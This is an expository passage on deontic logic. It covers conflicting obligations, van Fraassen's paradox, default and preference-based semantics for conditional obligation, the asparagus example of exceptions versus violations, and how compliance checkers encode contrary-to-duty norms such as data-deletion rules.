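In *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), van Fraassen argued that deontic logic should leave this dispute open. He opposed the axiological thesis, the view that what ought to be done is whatever is better on the whole by some scale of values. Innala (2000) reconstructs the argument in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*. The view that some conflicts have no resolution is a tenable ethical position, but the axiological thesis rules it out. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and how they work, should not rule out tenable ethical positions. The axiological thesis therefore does not belong to metaethics, and deontic logic should not rest on it. If this is right, system CD, van Fraassen's own 1972 axiom system for conditional obligation, can only be the logic of one kind of ethical theory.

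Innala objects that no philosophical logic could meet this standard. One survey of logics that combine necessity with "all" and "some" covers eleven systems, which differ over questions such as how names refer and what exists in other possible worlds. Each excludes some tenable theory of necessity. The right logic of time differs between Newton's universe and Einstein's. Even classical logic excludes true contradictions, which some logicians accept. Innala concludes that a deontic logic formalises a particular concept or theory of obligation, and defends an ordering account as the logic of moral obligation.

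Innala is right that neutrality is too much to ask of every logic, but there is a more modest reason to want one that allows dilemmas. Goble (2009) observes in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* that conflicts of norms look common, although standard deontic logic makes them logically impossible. People who believe they are in a conflict still have to work out what else they ought to do. Removing only A2 from system D does not help them, because it leads to deontic explosion. Aggregation turns O(A) and O(¬A) into O(A∧¬A), and inheritance then makes everything else obligatory, so the man with two promises would also have a duty to rob a bank. A logic of dilemmas has to restrict aggregation or inheritance as well as drop A2.

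### Imperatives instead of values

Van Fraassen's 1973 paper replaces the scale of values with a set of imperatives in force, such as "Visit Mary" and "Visit Martha". This makes it a norm-based account, which derives obligations from an explicit list of norms. In the simplest version, O(A) is true when A is necessary for fulfilling some single imperative. The man then has a duty to visit each woman but no duty to visit both, because no single imperative requires both visits. Van Fraassen considered a logic of this kind but, according to Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (2003), backed away from it as too weak.

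The weakness appears when someone is subject to the imperatives "Honour your father or your mother" and "Do not honour your mother". He ought to honour his father, but the simple rule does not make this obligatory, because neither imperative requires it on its own.

Under van Fraassen's better rule, an outcome's score is the set of imperatives it fulfils. O(A) is true exactly when some outcome where A is true fulfils a set of imperatives that no outcome where A is false fulfils completely. Choosing ¬A would then mean giving up a combination of fulfilled imperatives that A allows.

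| Outcome | Imperatives it fulfils |
|---|---|
| He visits Mary | "Visit Mary" |
| He visits Martha | "Visit Martha" |
| He visits neither | None |

These scores produce a genuine conflict without an explosion.

- He ought to visit Mary, because no outcome without that visit fulfils "Visit Mary".
- He ought not to visit Mary, because no outcome with that visit fulfils "Visit Martha".
- He has no duty to visit both, because no outcome contains both visits.
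- He has no duty to rob a bank, because for every outcome with a robbery there is one without it that fulfils the same imperatives.

The rule also gives the right answer about the parents. Honouring only his father fulfils both imperatives, and he cannot fulfil both without honouring his father. So it ought to be that he honours his father.

We can turn this into a rule for conditional obligation by comparing only the outcomes that meet the condition, as van Fraassen did in 1972. Suppose the imperatives are "Do not steal" and "If you steal, make restitution", which counts as fulfilled if there is no theft. Not stealing fulfils both, stealing and making restitution fulfils only the second, and stealing and keeping the money fulfils neither. The thief therefore ought not to steal, and given that he steals, he ought to make restitution. Given the theft, he still has no duty to commit adultery,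 because adultery doesn't affect which imperatives he fulfils.

### Van Fraassen's paradox

The score rule states when an obligation holds, but van Fraassen also wanted to know which obligations follow from others. Unrestricted aggregation is too strong, because it joins the two promises, but dropping it altogether would lose the duty to honour one's father. An obvious compromise is consistent aggregation, which joins two obligations only if it is possible to fulfil both.

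Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, show that this compromise fails if the logic keeps inheritance, a difficulty they call van Fraassen's paradox. In the derivation below, p is the subject of a conflict and f is an unrelated sentence.

1. O(p). Assumption.
2. O(¬p). Assumption.
3. O(f∨p). From line 1, by inheritance.
4. O(f∧¬p). From lines 2 and 3, by consistent aggregation, since f∨p and ¬p are together equivalent to f∧¬p.
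5. O(f). From line 4, by inheritance.

f need only be compatible with ¬p. If a man ought to visit Mary and also ought not to, it follows that he ought to rob a bank, provided he can do so without visiting Mary. This is deontic explosion again, even though we never joined two obligations that he could not fulfil together.

The last two steps have the same form as the good argument about the parents, which goes from O(f∨m) and O(¬m) to O(f∧¬m) and then to O(f). The two arguments differ in the source of their first premise. An imperative demands that one honour one's father or mother, but no imperative demands that the man rob a bank or visit Mary, and O(f∨p) is true only because an imperative demands that he visit Mary. Since the two premises have the same form when written with O, no rule that depends only on the form of the premises can accept the good argument and reject the bad one.

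This led van Fraassen to ask whether the logic of "ought" can stand on its own or needs a language that also mentions imperatives. An axiologist derives duties from a scale of values, and van Fraassen believed that "in the simple cases the axiologist's logic is substantially correct". He left it to others to state precisely which cases are simple.

A case is not always simple when there is no conflict about the sentence in question. That test does separate the bad argument, where O(p) and O(¬p) are both true, from the case where nothing requires anyone to honour his mother. But suppose one instruction tells Jones to be in Paris tonight and to phone his father or his mother, and another tells him to be in London tonight and not to phone his mother. By the score rule, he ought to phone one of his parents, he ought not to phone his mother, and it is not the case that he ought to phone her. Yet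 he has no duty to phone his father, because he can obey the first instruction by phoning his mother from Paris and the second by phoning nobody from London. The conflict is about where he should be, and it affects whom he should phone only because each instruction covers both.

The same example shows a weakness of the score rule. If we split the two instructions into four imperatives, two about cities and two about phoning, Jones can obey both phoning imperatives wherever he goes, so he ought to phone his father. The rule's answer therefore depends on how we divide the demands, which we have to decide before we can apply it.

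### Putting the steps in order

Van der Torre and Tan avoid the paradox by controlling the order of steps in a proof. The good argument joins two premises and then weakens the result, while the bad one weakens a premise first, in line 3, and then joins it to another. They therefore divide every proof into two phases, with a different operator for each. Premises use O₁, which allows consistent aggregation but not inheritance, and conclusions use O₂, which allows inheritance but not aggregation. We may infer O₂(A) from O₁(A), but not the reverse.

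The duty to honour one's father still follows, since we can derive O₁(f∧¬m), then O₂(f∧¬m), then O₂(f). The paradox does not arise, because we cannot derive O₁(f∨p), and although O₂(f∨p) follows, we cannot join it to O₂(¬p).

They find the same mistake in the contrary-to-duty paradoxes. In the gentle murder case, M is again the murder and G the gentle murder.

1. O(¬M). The primary obligation.
2. O(¬G). From line 1, by inheritance, since a gentle murder is a murder.
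3. O(¬G/M). From line 2, by strengthening the condition.
4. O(G/M). The contrary-to-duty obligation.
5. O(G∧¬G/M). From lines 3 and 4, by aggregation.

Allowing strengthening only when the agent can still fulfil the obligation under the new condition blocks the direct step from O(¬M) to O(¬M/M), but it doesn't block line 3, because Smith can murder Jones without being gentle. In the two-phase logic, strengthening belongs to the first phase and inheritance to the second, so line 3 cannot follow line 2. Line 3 also fails under van Fraassen's value rule, which does not allow strengthening at all. The advantage of keeping a restricted form of strengthening is that "Smith should not kill Jones" still implies that he should not kill Jones in the morning.

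This has two drawbacks. First, Smith can still repay a loan that Jones has forgiven, so under the restricted rule he would have to repay it, as he would in Carmo and Jones's system. Second, nobody can use a conclusion as a premise in a further argument that needs aggregation, so someone who has derived two harmless duties in separate proofs has to go back to the original premises to find out whether he ought to do both.

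For unconditional obligations, the two phases give much the same results as the score rule. They let us join any premises that we can fulfil together and then infer whatever follows, so if there are finitely many premises and they express the imperatives in force, both methods yield the same duties. The logic does not mention imperatives, but its O₁ statements serve the same role. The logic also has the problem about Paris and London, because the duties we derive can depend on whether we write an instruction as one premise or two.

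### Outcomes that cannot be compared

Without using imperatives or a second operator, Goble keeps a ranking of worlds but allows some pairs to be incomparable, so that neither world is at least as good as the other. On his rule, O(A/B) is true when A and B are both true in some world, and there is no world at least as good as that one where B is true and A is false.

If every two worlds are comparable, "not at least as good" means "worse", and the rule gives the same results as van Fraassen's value rule. The resulting logic has the same theorems as system CD. Without comparability, the two rules can give different results. If visiting Mary and visiting Martha are incomparable, no world with a visit to Martha is at least as good as one with a visit to Mary, and the reverse is also true. On Goble's rule, the man therefore ought to visit Mary and also ought not to. Van Fraassen's original wording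 would still exclude the conflict, because it requires an outcome that is better than all its rivals, and no outcome here is.

The logic of these rankings is called DP. It keeps inheritance under a fixed condition, and nothing impossible is ever obligatory in it. To allow conflicts it gives up three principles of CD:

- O(A/C) ⊃ ¬O(¬A/C), which excludes conflicts.
- Aggregation under a single condition.
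- O(A⊃B/C) ⊃ (O(A/C) ⊃ O(B/C)), the conditional version of A3.

Goble proves that DP also describes a different kind of model, which makes the loss of aggregation easier to understand. This model has several complete rankings instead of one ranking with gaps, and A is obligatory given B if at least one ranking makes it so. One ranking might reflect what the man owes to Mary and another what he owes to Martha. When two obligations come from different rankings, there may be no ranking that makes doing both obligatory.

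This blocks van Fraassen's paradox at line 4, but it also blocks the conclusion that one ought to honour one's father, along with many harmless conclusions. For example, if Jones ought to pay his rent and ought to feed his cat, we cannot infer in DP that he ought to do both. We cannot simply restore aggregation, because Goble shows that adding it to P, the one-place version of the logic, brings back all of system D, including the ban on conflicts.

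DP also loses deontic detachment. In Chisholm's case, suppose doing neither is better than going and telling, going without telling is incomparable with both, and telling without going is worse than all three. Jones ought to go, since no world where he stays is at least as good as the one where he goes without telling. Given that he goes, he ought to tell, since going without telling is not at least as good as going and telling. But he has no unconditional duty to tell, because doing neither is better than both worlds where he tells.

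Later logicians tried to recover some of the lost inferences. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte (2010), in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, start from an extension of P in which prima facie obligations do not aggregate. They add an adaptive logic, which applies a rule as far as the premises allow and withdraws conclusions when a conflict is found. Goble also explored the opposite approach, which restricts inheritance. If an obligation passes to its consequences only when nothing forbids fulfilling it, O(p) no longer yields O(f∨p) once O(¬p) is true, and the derivation of the paradox stops at line 3. But a man who ought to visit Mary, and also ought not to, can then no longer infer that he ought to visit someone.

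### Reasons with priorities

None of these methods can represent one duty as outweighing another. If someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way, the score rule puts him in a dilemma because he cannot fulfill both imperatives, although nobody would think he is in one.

The philosopher John Horty developed van Fraassen's idea with default logic, which studies rules that hold unless something defeats them. The rule that birds fly, for example, fails for penguins. Horty treats a conditional "ought" as a default that links a reason to an act. In "if you have promised to come, come", the promise is the reason and coming is the act. He also gives some defaults priority over others.

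1. A default is triggered if its condition follows from the facts, together with the conclusions of any defaults already accepted.
2. It is overridden if a triggered default with higher priority requires something incompatible.
3. It is binding, relative to a set of accepted defaults, if it is triggered, is not overridden, and does not contradict the facts or the conclusions of that set.
4. A set of defaults is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. The facts, the conclusions of a stable set and everything that follows from them make up an extension.

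There may be several extensions, so obligation can be defined in two ways. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book of that name, compares them to credulous and sceptical reasoning with defaults. In the conflict-allowing logic, A ought to be the case if it belongs to at least one extension, while the disjunctive logic requires that it belong to all of them.

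In the lunch case, both defaults are triggered, but the default about rescuing the child has priority and overrides the one about the promise, so the only stable set contains just the rescue default. In the twins case, someone has accidentally promised to dine with each of two twins on the same evening, and neither promise has priority. Accepting either default excludes the other, so there are two stable sets and two extensions.

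| Case | Conflict-allowing logic | Disjunctive logic |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch and the drowning child | He ought to rescue the child and miss lunch | The same |
| Dinner with the twins | He ought to dine with the first, and he ought to dine with the second | He ought to dine with one or the other |
| "Honour your father or your mother" and "Do not honour your mother" | He ought to honour his father | The same |

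The dinner conflict does not imply a duty to rob a bank in either logic, because the robbery belongs to neither extension. Van Fraassen's paradox also fails, because "he robs a bank or dines with the first twin" belongs to one extension and "he does not dine with the first twin" to the other, and we can combine sentences only within a single extension. When the defaults are finite in number and have no conditions or priorities, the conflict-allowing logic gives the same duties as the score rule. So Horty answers van Fraassen's question by saying that the logic does have to mention something behind the "oughts", namely reasons.

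Horty evaluates O(A/B) by adding B to the facts and working out the extensions again. This explains why O(A/B) does not imply O(A/B & C). Given his promise, a man ought to go to lunch, but given the promise and the news that his wife has gone into labour, he ought to go to the hospital. The value rule can give both results only if it also implies that his wife ought not to go into labour. Horty's logic does not imply this, because the news only triggers a default with higher priority.

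Given that a man steals, it follows that he ought to steal, because every extension contains the facts. Van Fraassen's 1972 logic has the same result. The default against stealing contradicts a fact, so it is no longer binding, and only the unconditional obligation still shows that he did wrong.

The priorities also have to be supplied from outside the logic. Some reflect the importance of what is at stake, while others may reflect that one rule is a specific exception to another.

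The two logics differ only where priorities don't settle a conflict. The disjunctive logic is close to Brink's position, and the duties it yields satisfy aggregation and A2 whenever there is at least one extension. Both principles fail in the conflict-allowing logic, as they do under van Fraassen's score rule. Someone who believes in dilemmas can therefore agree with Brink about which reasons the man has and how they rank, but disagree about whether, after dining with one twin, he has failed in a duty to the other.

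## How can a logic tell an exception from a violation?

Van Fraassen thought that unconditional obligations normally have exceptions, so he rejected strengthening the condition. His logic therefore doesn't imply that John has a duty to marry the woman he has shot, but it also blocks inferences that people ordinarily make. If parents tell a child not to eat with her fingers, she will understand that the rule applies to soup, on Tuesdays and at her grandmother's house. In van Fraassen's logic, the rule implies none of this, because for almost any circumstance C, some ranking of outcomes makes O(¬f) true and O(¬f/C) false, where f means that someone eats with her fingers.

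The gap matters because van Fraassen's rule for applying the logic is that people should act on what is obligatory given everything they know to be fixed, which always includes details such as the day of the week. Someone who knew the value of every outcome could work out what is obligatory under so detailed a condition, but someone who knows only a list of rules cannot derive this from O(¬f).

Prakken and Sergot defend some form of inheritance because anyone who must not kill should surely be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling. But that inference is about a more specific act, while the child needs a conclusion about more specific circumstances, which inheritance does not provide.

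Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the strengthening problem. We want to apply a general duty as widely as possible, but not to its exceptions. One approach keeps the logic unchanged and adds a missing premise, usually a permission. In van Fraassen's logic, O(¬f) implies O(¬f/C) as long as C is permitted, so the child could reason from the rule and the premise that she may have soup. But nobody states a permission for every circumstance. The approach also fails when a permitted circumstance is an exception.

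### Asparagus

In 1993 Horty illustrated the problem with three rules of etiquette:

1. O(¬f). You ought not to eat with your fingers.
2. O(n). You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
3. O(f/a). If your host serves asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

| Conclusion | Wanted from rule 1 alone? | Wanted from all three rules? |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬f): you ought not to eat with your fingers | Yes | Yes |
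| O(¬f/a): given asparagus, you ought not to eat with your fingers | Yes | No |
| O(n/a): given asparagus, you ought to use your napkin | No | Yes |
| O(¬a): your host ought not to serve asparagus | No | No |

O(¬f/a) should follow from rule 1 but stop following once we add rule 3. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, one in which adding premises can remove a conclusion. Van Fraassen's system, like most logics, is not nonmonotonic. Horty's default logic and other norm-based accounts are, but Horty doubted that anyone could successfully add this feature to an ordering account.

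Researchers studying default reasoning had already met a similar problem. Penguins are an exception to "birds fly", but we still want to infer that they have wings. In the early 1990s, Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* applied methods from that field to obligation. It began with an ordering logic in which Arabella, who has not bought her train ticket, ought not to call her grandmother. Adding the irrelevant fact that it will rain blocked this conclusion, because the rules did not exclude a ranking on which rain made a difference. Boutilier solved this with Judea Pearl's System Z, which assumes that every world is as good as the rules allow, so rain makes no difference and the conclusion returns.

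System Z still fails to imply the napkin duty, O(n/a). If there is asparagus, you have to break rule 1 or rule 3, and the best you can do is break only the more general one. Rule 2 is equally general, and System Z does not count a second breach at the same level, so it treats also leaving your napkin on the table as no worse. Boutilier acknowledged this kind of defect. Daniel Lehmann's later lexicographic method counts the breaches at each level, and so restores O(n/a). But both methods also imply O(¬a), which is an unwanted result.

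### The prohibited exception

O(¬a) follows from rules 1 and 3 whenever we can compare every outcome with every other. If asparagus is permitted, rule 1 implies O(¬f/a) under van Fraassen's value rule. That contradicts rule 3, so asparagus is not permitted, and O(¬a) is true.

The same result holds on accounts that define obligation by the best worlds. Suppose one of the best worlds of all contained asparagus. By rule 1, nobody in that world would use their fingers. But it would also be one of the best worlds with asparagus, and by rule 3 everyone in those worlds uses their fingers. This is a contradiction, so none of the best worlds of all contains asparagus.

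On Goble's ordering account, which allows incomparable worlds, O(¬a) need not follow. This doesn't help much, because if O(¬f) holds on Goble's rule and O(¬a) does not, then O(¬f/a) must hold, and a guest with asparagus both ought and ought not to use her fingers.

Parent calls the inference to O(¬a) the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". The mistake is clear here because there is nothing wrong with serving asparagus, but it is easy to overlook when the exception is unwelcome anyway. In an example from *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (Delgrande 2020), the first aid rule is to give an overheated person water, unless the person is less than fully conscious and might breathe it in. By the same proof, an overheated person ought to be fully conscious, and few would object to that conclusion.

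Changing the values does not solve the problem.

| Outcome | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, no fingers | 10 | 10 |
| Asparagus, fingers | 8 | 10 |
| No asparagus, fingers | 3 | 3 |
| Asparagus, no fingers | 3 | 3 |

Both rankings make O(f/a) true. Ranking A also makes O(¬f) true, because 10 is higher than 8, but this makes O(¬a) true as well. Ranking B avoids O(¬a) by making the two polite dinners equally good. But then the best dinner with fingers is as good as the best without, so O(¬f), the general ban on eating with your fingers, is no longer true. Parent calls this the drowning effect, in which the logic no longer implies a duty that should still be in force.

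Delgrande's method produces ranking B, with pizza in place of asparagus, and so loses the general rule. This loss matters even for Delgrande's aim, which was to find the best outcome in given circumstances, not to provide a logic of obligation. In the paper's introduction, Delgrande considers someone who is eating out on a Thursday and expects that in the best outcome this person does not eat with the hands. The method does not give that result, because eating pizza by hand ties for best.

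### Killing gently

"Do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" have the same form as the rules about fingers and asparagus. In both pairs, the special rule applies in narrower circumstances than the general one and requires something incompatible with it. By the same proof, the condition of the special rule ought not to arise. This is correct here, since it only repeats the ban on killing. Someone who kills gently obeys the special rule but still violates the ban, whereas a guest who eats asparagus with her fingers violates no rule. A ranking like A therefore suits killing, and a ranking like B suits asparagus.

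A logic can also drown a duty by treating a violation as an exception. Suppose we read "if there is a fence, it must be white" as an exception to the ban on fences. Once there is a fence, we can no longer infer that there should be none, so we cannot report that the owner has broken the ban. Parent traces this objection to a 1996 paper in which Prakken and Sergot criticized early nonmonotonic logics of obligation.

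Delgrande's method can treat a violation as an exception, depending on how a rule is worded. It excuses a breach of a general rule whenever the condition of a conflicting, more specific rule is true. Delgrande pairs the ban on murder with the rule "if you murder, be gentle". Being gentle doesn't logically conflict with not murdering, so the ban stays in force, and the method correctly ranks gentle murder below no murder. But if we write the rule as "if you murder, murder gently", it does conflict with the ban. The method then excuses the murder and ranks a gentle murder equal to no murder.

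In the 1990s, van der Torre and Tan's *Contextual Deontic Logic* had guarded against a related mistake by attaching an "unless" clause to each obligation. Suppose you ought to buy apples or pears, and ought not to buy apples. It follows that you ought to buy pears, but if you have already bought apples, you have no duty to buy pears as well. Their logic therefore yields "buy pears, unless you buy apples", so the duty to buy pears does not apply once you have violated the obligation not to buy apples. They stressed that obligations limited in this way differ fundamentally from obligations that lapse in exceptional circumstances. In the terms used in van der Torre's doctoral thesis, an exception "cancels" a duty, while a violation "overshadows" it but leaves it in force.

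### Parent's two rankings

Parent proposes keeping ranking B but ignoring unusual worlds when asking what ought to be done in general. "You ought not to eat with your fingers" then applies to ordinary dinners, at which there is no asparagus. This requires two rankings of worlds, one by goodness and one by normality.

The system takes as input a finite list of obligations, a finite list of expectations of the form "if A, then normally B", and a set of hard facts about what is possible. It then works in four steps.

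Step 1 identifies the exceptions. One obligation overrides another when three conditions are met:

- The two cannot both be fulfilled, given the hard facts.
- The condition of the overriding obligation logically implies the condition of the other, but not the reverse. In other words, the overriding obligation is more specific.
- It is logically possible to fulfill the general obligation while the condition of the specific one is true.

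The last requirement, which Tan and van der Torre proposed in 1995, excludes contrary-to-duty obligations. A guest served asparagus can still keep her fingers off it, so rule 3 overrides rule 1. Nobody can kill and obey the ban on killing, so "if you kill, kill gently" does not override the ban. The rule about white fences doesn't override the ban on fences either.

Step 2 ranks worlds by how good they are, following Delgrande. For each world, we list the obligations it violates, leaving out any that another obligation overrides there. One world is at least as good as another if every obligation on its list is also on the other's. If each list contains an obligation the other lacks, the worlds are incomparable.

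Step 3 ranks worlds by how normal they are, following Lehmann. We first sort the expectations by how specific they are. A world is more normal if it goes against fewer of the most specific expectations, and the less specific ones only break ties.

Ranking worlds by how normal they are and ranking them by how good they are require different methods because exceptions affect the two rankings differently. For example, there might normally be no asparagus at dinner, except at a certain restaurant, where there normally is. Asparagus at the restaurant goes against the general expectation, and a dinner there without it goes against the specific one. If we only compared lists of the expectations each dinner goes against, neither would be more normal than the other, and we could not conclude that the restaurant normally serves asparagus. Lehmann's method correctly ranks a dinner elsewhere without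 asparagus as the most normal, then any dinner with it, and finally a dinner at the restaurant without it. The expected exception still ranks below the ordinary case, which is right for normality. A penguin is an unusual bird, and a penguin that flies is more unusual still. But a guest who correctly follows an exception to a duty has done nothing even slightly wrong, so it would be a mistake to use Lehmann's method to rank worlds by how good they are.

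Step 4 combines the rankings. It compares the most normal worlds in which A and B are both true with the most normal worlds in which A is true and B is false. O(B/A) is true when, for some world in the first group, no world in the second group is at least as good. If the list of expectations is empty, all worlds are equally normal, and this condition becomes Goble's rule.

We can apply the system to Horty's three rules, with the single expectation that hosts normally do not serve asparagus. In the table, we assume that your napkin is on your lap. If it isn't, the world also violates rule 2.

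| Dinner | Normal? | Obligations violated |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, no fingers | Yes | None |
| No asparagus, fingers | Yes | Rule 1 |
| Asparagus, fingers | No | None, because rule 3 overrides rule 1 |
| Asparagus, no fingers | No | Rule 3 |

The results match what we wanted.

- O(¬f) is true. The most normal dinners, with or without fingers, have no asparagus. Among these, every dinner with fingers violates rule 1, and one without fingers violates nothing.
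- O(f/a) is true and O(¬f/a) is false. Given asparagus, using your fingers need not violate anything, but not using them violates rule 3.
- O(n/a) is true, because without your napkin you violate rule 2 whether or not there is asparagus.
- O(¬a) is false. A dinner with asparagus and fingers violates nothing, so it is as good as any dinner without asparagus.

If we remove the expectation, O(¬f) becomes false, because eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as any dinner without fingers. The ban on eating with your fingers therefore depends on the second ranking.

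Parent's own version of the example also includes the expectation about the restaurant. The results above still hold, but it now also follows that, given only that you are at the restaurant, you ought to eat with your fingers, because the most normal dinners there include asparagus.

The formula O(¬f) is true in every world of this model, including those where you eat asparagus with your fingers. If we counted a violation wherever O(¬f) and f are both true, we would wrongly accuse a guest who had followed the rules. To tell an exception from a violation, we have to consult the lists from step 2. Under those lists, a white fence still counts as a violation of the ban, as it should.

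### How far the method reaches

Parent proves that if O(B/A) is on the list and nothing on the list overrides it, then O(B/A∧C) follows for any C that can be true together with A and B. John's duty to marry Suzy Mae lapses after he shoots her because the marriage is no longer possible, so this last condition fails. The theorem doesn't cover the ban on eating with your fingers, which has an exception for asparagus. In the example, the ban still applies when there is soup, since the most normal dinners with soup have no asparagus.

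The other result gives the conditions under which an obligation survives its exceptions. Each exception must be recorded as abnormal, the obligation must be possible to fulfill, and its fulfillment must not already be assumed to be normal. So someone has to supply an expectation for every exception. In a household that has asparagus every night, the general ban on eating with fingers would disappear. This would be strange if "normal" meant "frequent", since how often an exception arises should not decide whether there is a duty. Parent treats the expectation more as a way to fix the default context, and on that reading the household's rule could still apply to dinners without asparagus.

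The test for contrary-to-duty obligations also depends on how we write the rules, because it considers only what is logically possible and ignores the hard facts. Suppose a code bans fences and adds, "if there are pickets, there must be a white fence", and it is a hard fact that pickets cannot exist without a fence. Logic alone does not exclude pickets without a fence, so the second rule counts as an exception, and an owner with a white picket fence violates nothing. Changing the condition to "if there is a fence with pickets" solves the problem, as would including the hard facts in the test.

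Some exceptions make an act optional instead of forbidding it. If Jones forgives Smith's loan, Smith may repay it or not. Delgrande writes "if B, A is permitted" as the rule "if A and B, then A". Nobody can break such a rule, but it can override others. In this case, the rule is "if Jones has forgiven the loan and Smith does not repay it, then Smith does not repay it". Delgrande's method then excuses Smith from repaying and leaves Jones free to forgive. No choice of values in van Fraassen's logic can do both and keep the original duty to repay, but Delgrande's method also loses that duty, by drowning it. Parent's second ranking might have saved the duty, but the rule does not count as overriding under Parent's definition. Its condition includes Smith's not repaying, which contradicts the duty to repay, so the rule looks like a contrary-to-duty obligation. Parent leaves permissions that work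 as exceptions to future work.

The system also doesn't let one duty outweigh another unless the first is more specific. The lunch promise and the drowning child therefore still produce a dilemma, because neither condition implies the other. Delgrande suggests ranking rules so that no number of lapses in table manners could outweigh a killing. Parent calls such priorities the most important extension still to be made.

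Parent also proved a link with constrained input/output logic, a norm-based account in which facts go in and obligations come out. The translation writes the exceptions into the rules, so that rule 1, for example, becomes "if there is no asparagus, do not eat with your fingers". Given a condition as input, the input/output logic then produces exactly the obligations that hold under that condition.

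The theorem holds only if the list of expectations is empty, every consistent description is true in some world, and O(B/A) means that B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. If we use Parent's own rule from step 4 instead, the proof works in only one direction. Whatever the input/output logic produces is obligatory, as long as the condition is possible, but some obligations may be missing from the output. For example, if a man ought to visit Mary and also ought not to, both duties hold under Parent's rule, but the input/output logic produces neither.

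The theorem excludes expectations, so it covers only the part of the system in which general duties still drown. The rewritten rule 1 implies nothing about eating with the fingers until we add that there is no asparagus.

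## How are conditional norms written into systems that check what agents do?

A compliance checker is a program that compares an agent's actual or planned behaviour with a set of rules. The agent may be a company, a robot or another program. The checker applies its stored rules to the facts of a case to determine which duties the agent now has and which it has breached. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) lists further tasks, such as explaining why an action fails to comply, testing whether two regulations are consistent, and finding the smallest set of norms that clash.

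Three rules are enough to compare the main ways of storing norms:

1. Do not collect data without consent.
2. If you have collected data without consent, delete it.
3. If you have collected data without consent and have not deleted it, report it.

The last two are contrary-to-duty obligations. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, point out that the same pattern occurs in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A good checker should give these answers about a company subject to the rules:

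| Known facts | Owed now | Rules breached |
|---|---|---|
| No collection without consent | Not to collect | None |
| Collection, with time left to delete | To delete | 1 |
| Collection, then deletion | Nothing further | 1 |
| Collection, and no deletion by the deadline | To report | 1 and 2 |

### Pairs of inputs and outputs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It represents a norm as a pair (a, b), read "if a, then b", which is neither true nor false. The *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues) describes it as an operational theory. We put in the facts, follow a procedure, and treat the output as obligatory, instead of asking in which worlds an obligation is true.

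Let c mean that the company collects data without consent, d that it deletes the data, and r that it reports the collection. The rules become (⊤, ¬c), (c, d) and (c∧¬d, r), where ⊤ is any tautology, so the first rule always applies. The simplest procedure, out₁, has three steps:

1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them logically.
2. Find every pair whose first part is among these sentences, and collect the second parts.
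3. Add everything that follows logically from what you have collected.

If the company has collected data and missed the deadline for deleting it, all three rules apply, and out₁ gives ¬c, d and r. Only r is useful as advice, because ¬c and d contradict the facts. Makinson and van der Torre therefore added a constraint in 2001 that uses only the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts. Here the only such set contains just the third rule, so the company ought to report.

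Chisholm's example works the same way. The pairs are (⊤, H), (H, T) and (¬H, ¬T), and the fact is ¬H (Jones does not go).

1. Without the constraint, the first and third pairs apply, and the output contains H and ¬T.
2. H contradicts the fact, so no acceptable set of rules can include the first pair.
3. The largest acceptable set contains the second and third pairs.
4. The second pair does not apply, since Jones does not go, so the constrained output is ¬T and whatever follows from it.

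The constrained output correctly includes Jones's obligation not to say he is coming. But it no longer contains H, so it doesn't show that he ought to have gone. To find the breach, the checker has to run the procedure again without the constraint and compare that output, which contains H, with the facts, which contain ¬H.

The second run works only with some versions of the procedure. In another version, out₃, outputs can trigger further rules, which gives a form of deontic detachment. With no facts, out₃ yields H and then T, while out₁ yields only H. But once Jones has stayed at home, out₃ adds H to an input that already contains ¬H. Everything follows from a contradiction, so every rule applies and everything becomes obligatory. The constraint still reduces the output to ¬T, but the unconstrained output is useless for finding breaches. A designer who wants deontic detachment could use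 constrained out₃ to find present duties and unconstrained out₁ to find breaches.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses a similar constraint, requiring the obligations that its rules produce to be consistent with the facts.

Input/output logic avoids two difficulties of the ordering account. Facts do not pass into the output, so the logic does not imply that a thief ought to steal given that he steals. Extra facts also cannot stop a rule from applying, so the company still has to report even if the data is medical. But exceptions cannot stop a rule from applying either, so someone has to write them into the conditions of the rules, as Parent's translation does, or add priorities. The constraint can also make the procedure slow, because n rules have 2ⁿ subsets and a simple search may have to test them all.

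### Chains of reparation

In 2006, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced an operator, ⊗, that joins a duty to whatever makes up for its breach. With it, the three data rules become one:

¬c ⊗ d ⊗ r

The first duty in the chain holds whenever the rule applies. Each later duty holds only if all the earlier ones were in force and the agent breached them. If the company has collected data and missed the deadline, we move past two breached duties and stop at the duty to report. A single pass along the chain therefore gives both the current duty and the list of breaches.

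The chain also contains information that the pairs lack. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, calls behaviour "weakly compliant" if it includes a breach that the agent has remedied. A company that collects data and then deletes it is weakly compliant, while one that does nothing further is not compliant at all.

Whether the second and third duties make up for a breach is a legal question. A regulator may want a report so that it can impose a fine, in which case reporting does not make the company even weakly compliant. Governatori accepts that some duties arising from a breach do not compensate for it. Anyone writing a chain has to decide this for each duty in it.

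Another advantage is that only a breach triggers the later duties. Suppose a law forbids collecting personal information without a court order and requires anyone who breaks this rule to destroy the information. If we wrote the second duty as "if you have collected personal information, destroy it", it would also apply to an agency with a court order to collect and keep the information. Our pairs avoid this problem only because c already includes the lack of consent.

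Chains are part of defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule yields its conclusion unless a conflicting rule defeats it. We could add a rule that a court order permits collection and give it priority over the ban. An agency with a court order then has no duty to refrain, so it breaches nothing and the later duties in the chain don't arise. The logic handles exceptions with priorities and violations with chains, but the person writing the rules has to decide which is which, whereas Parent's system identifies exceptions by a test.

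### Norms over time

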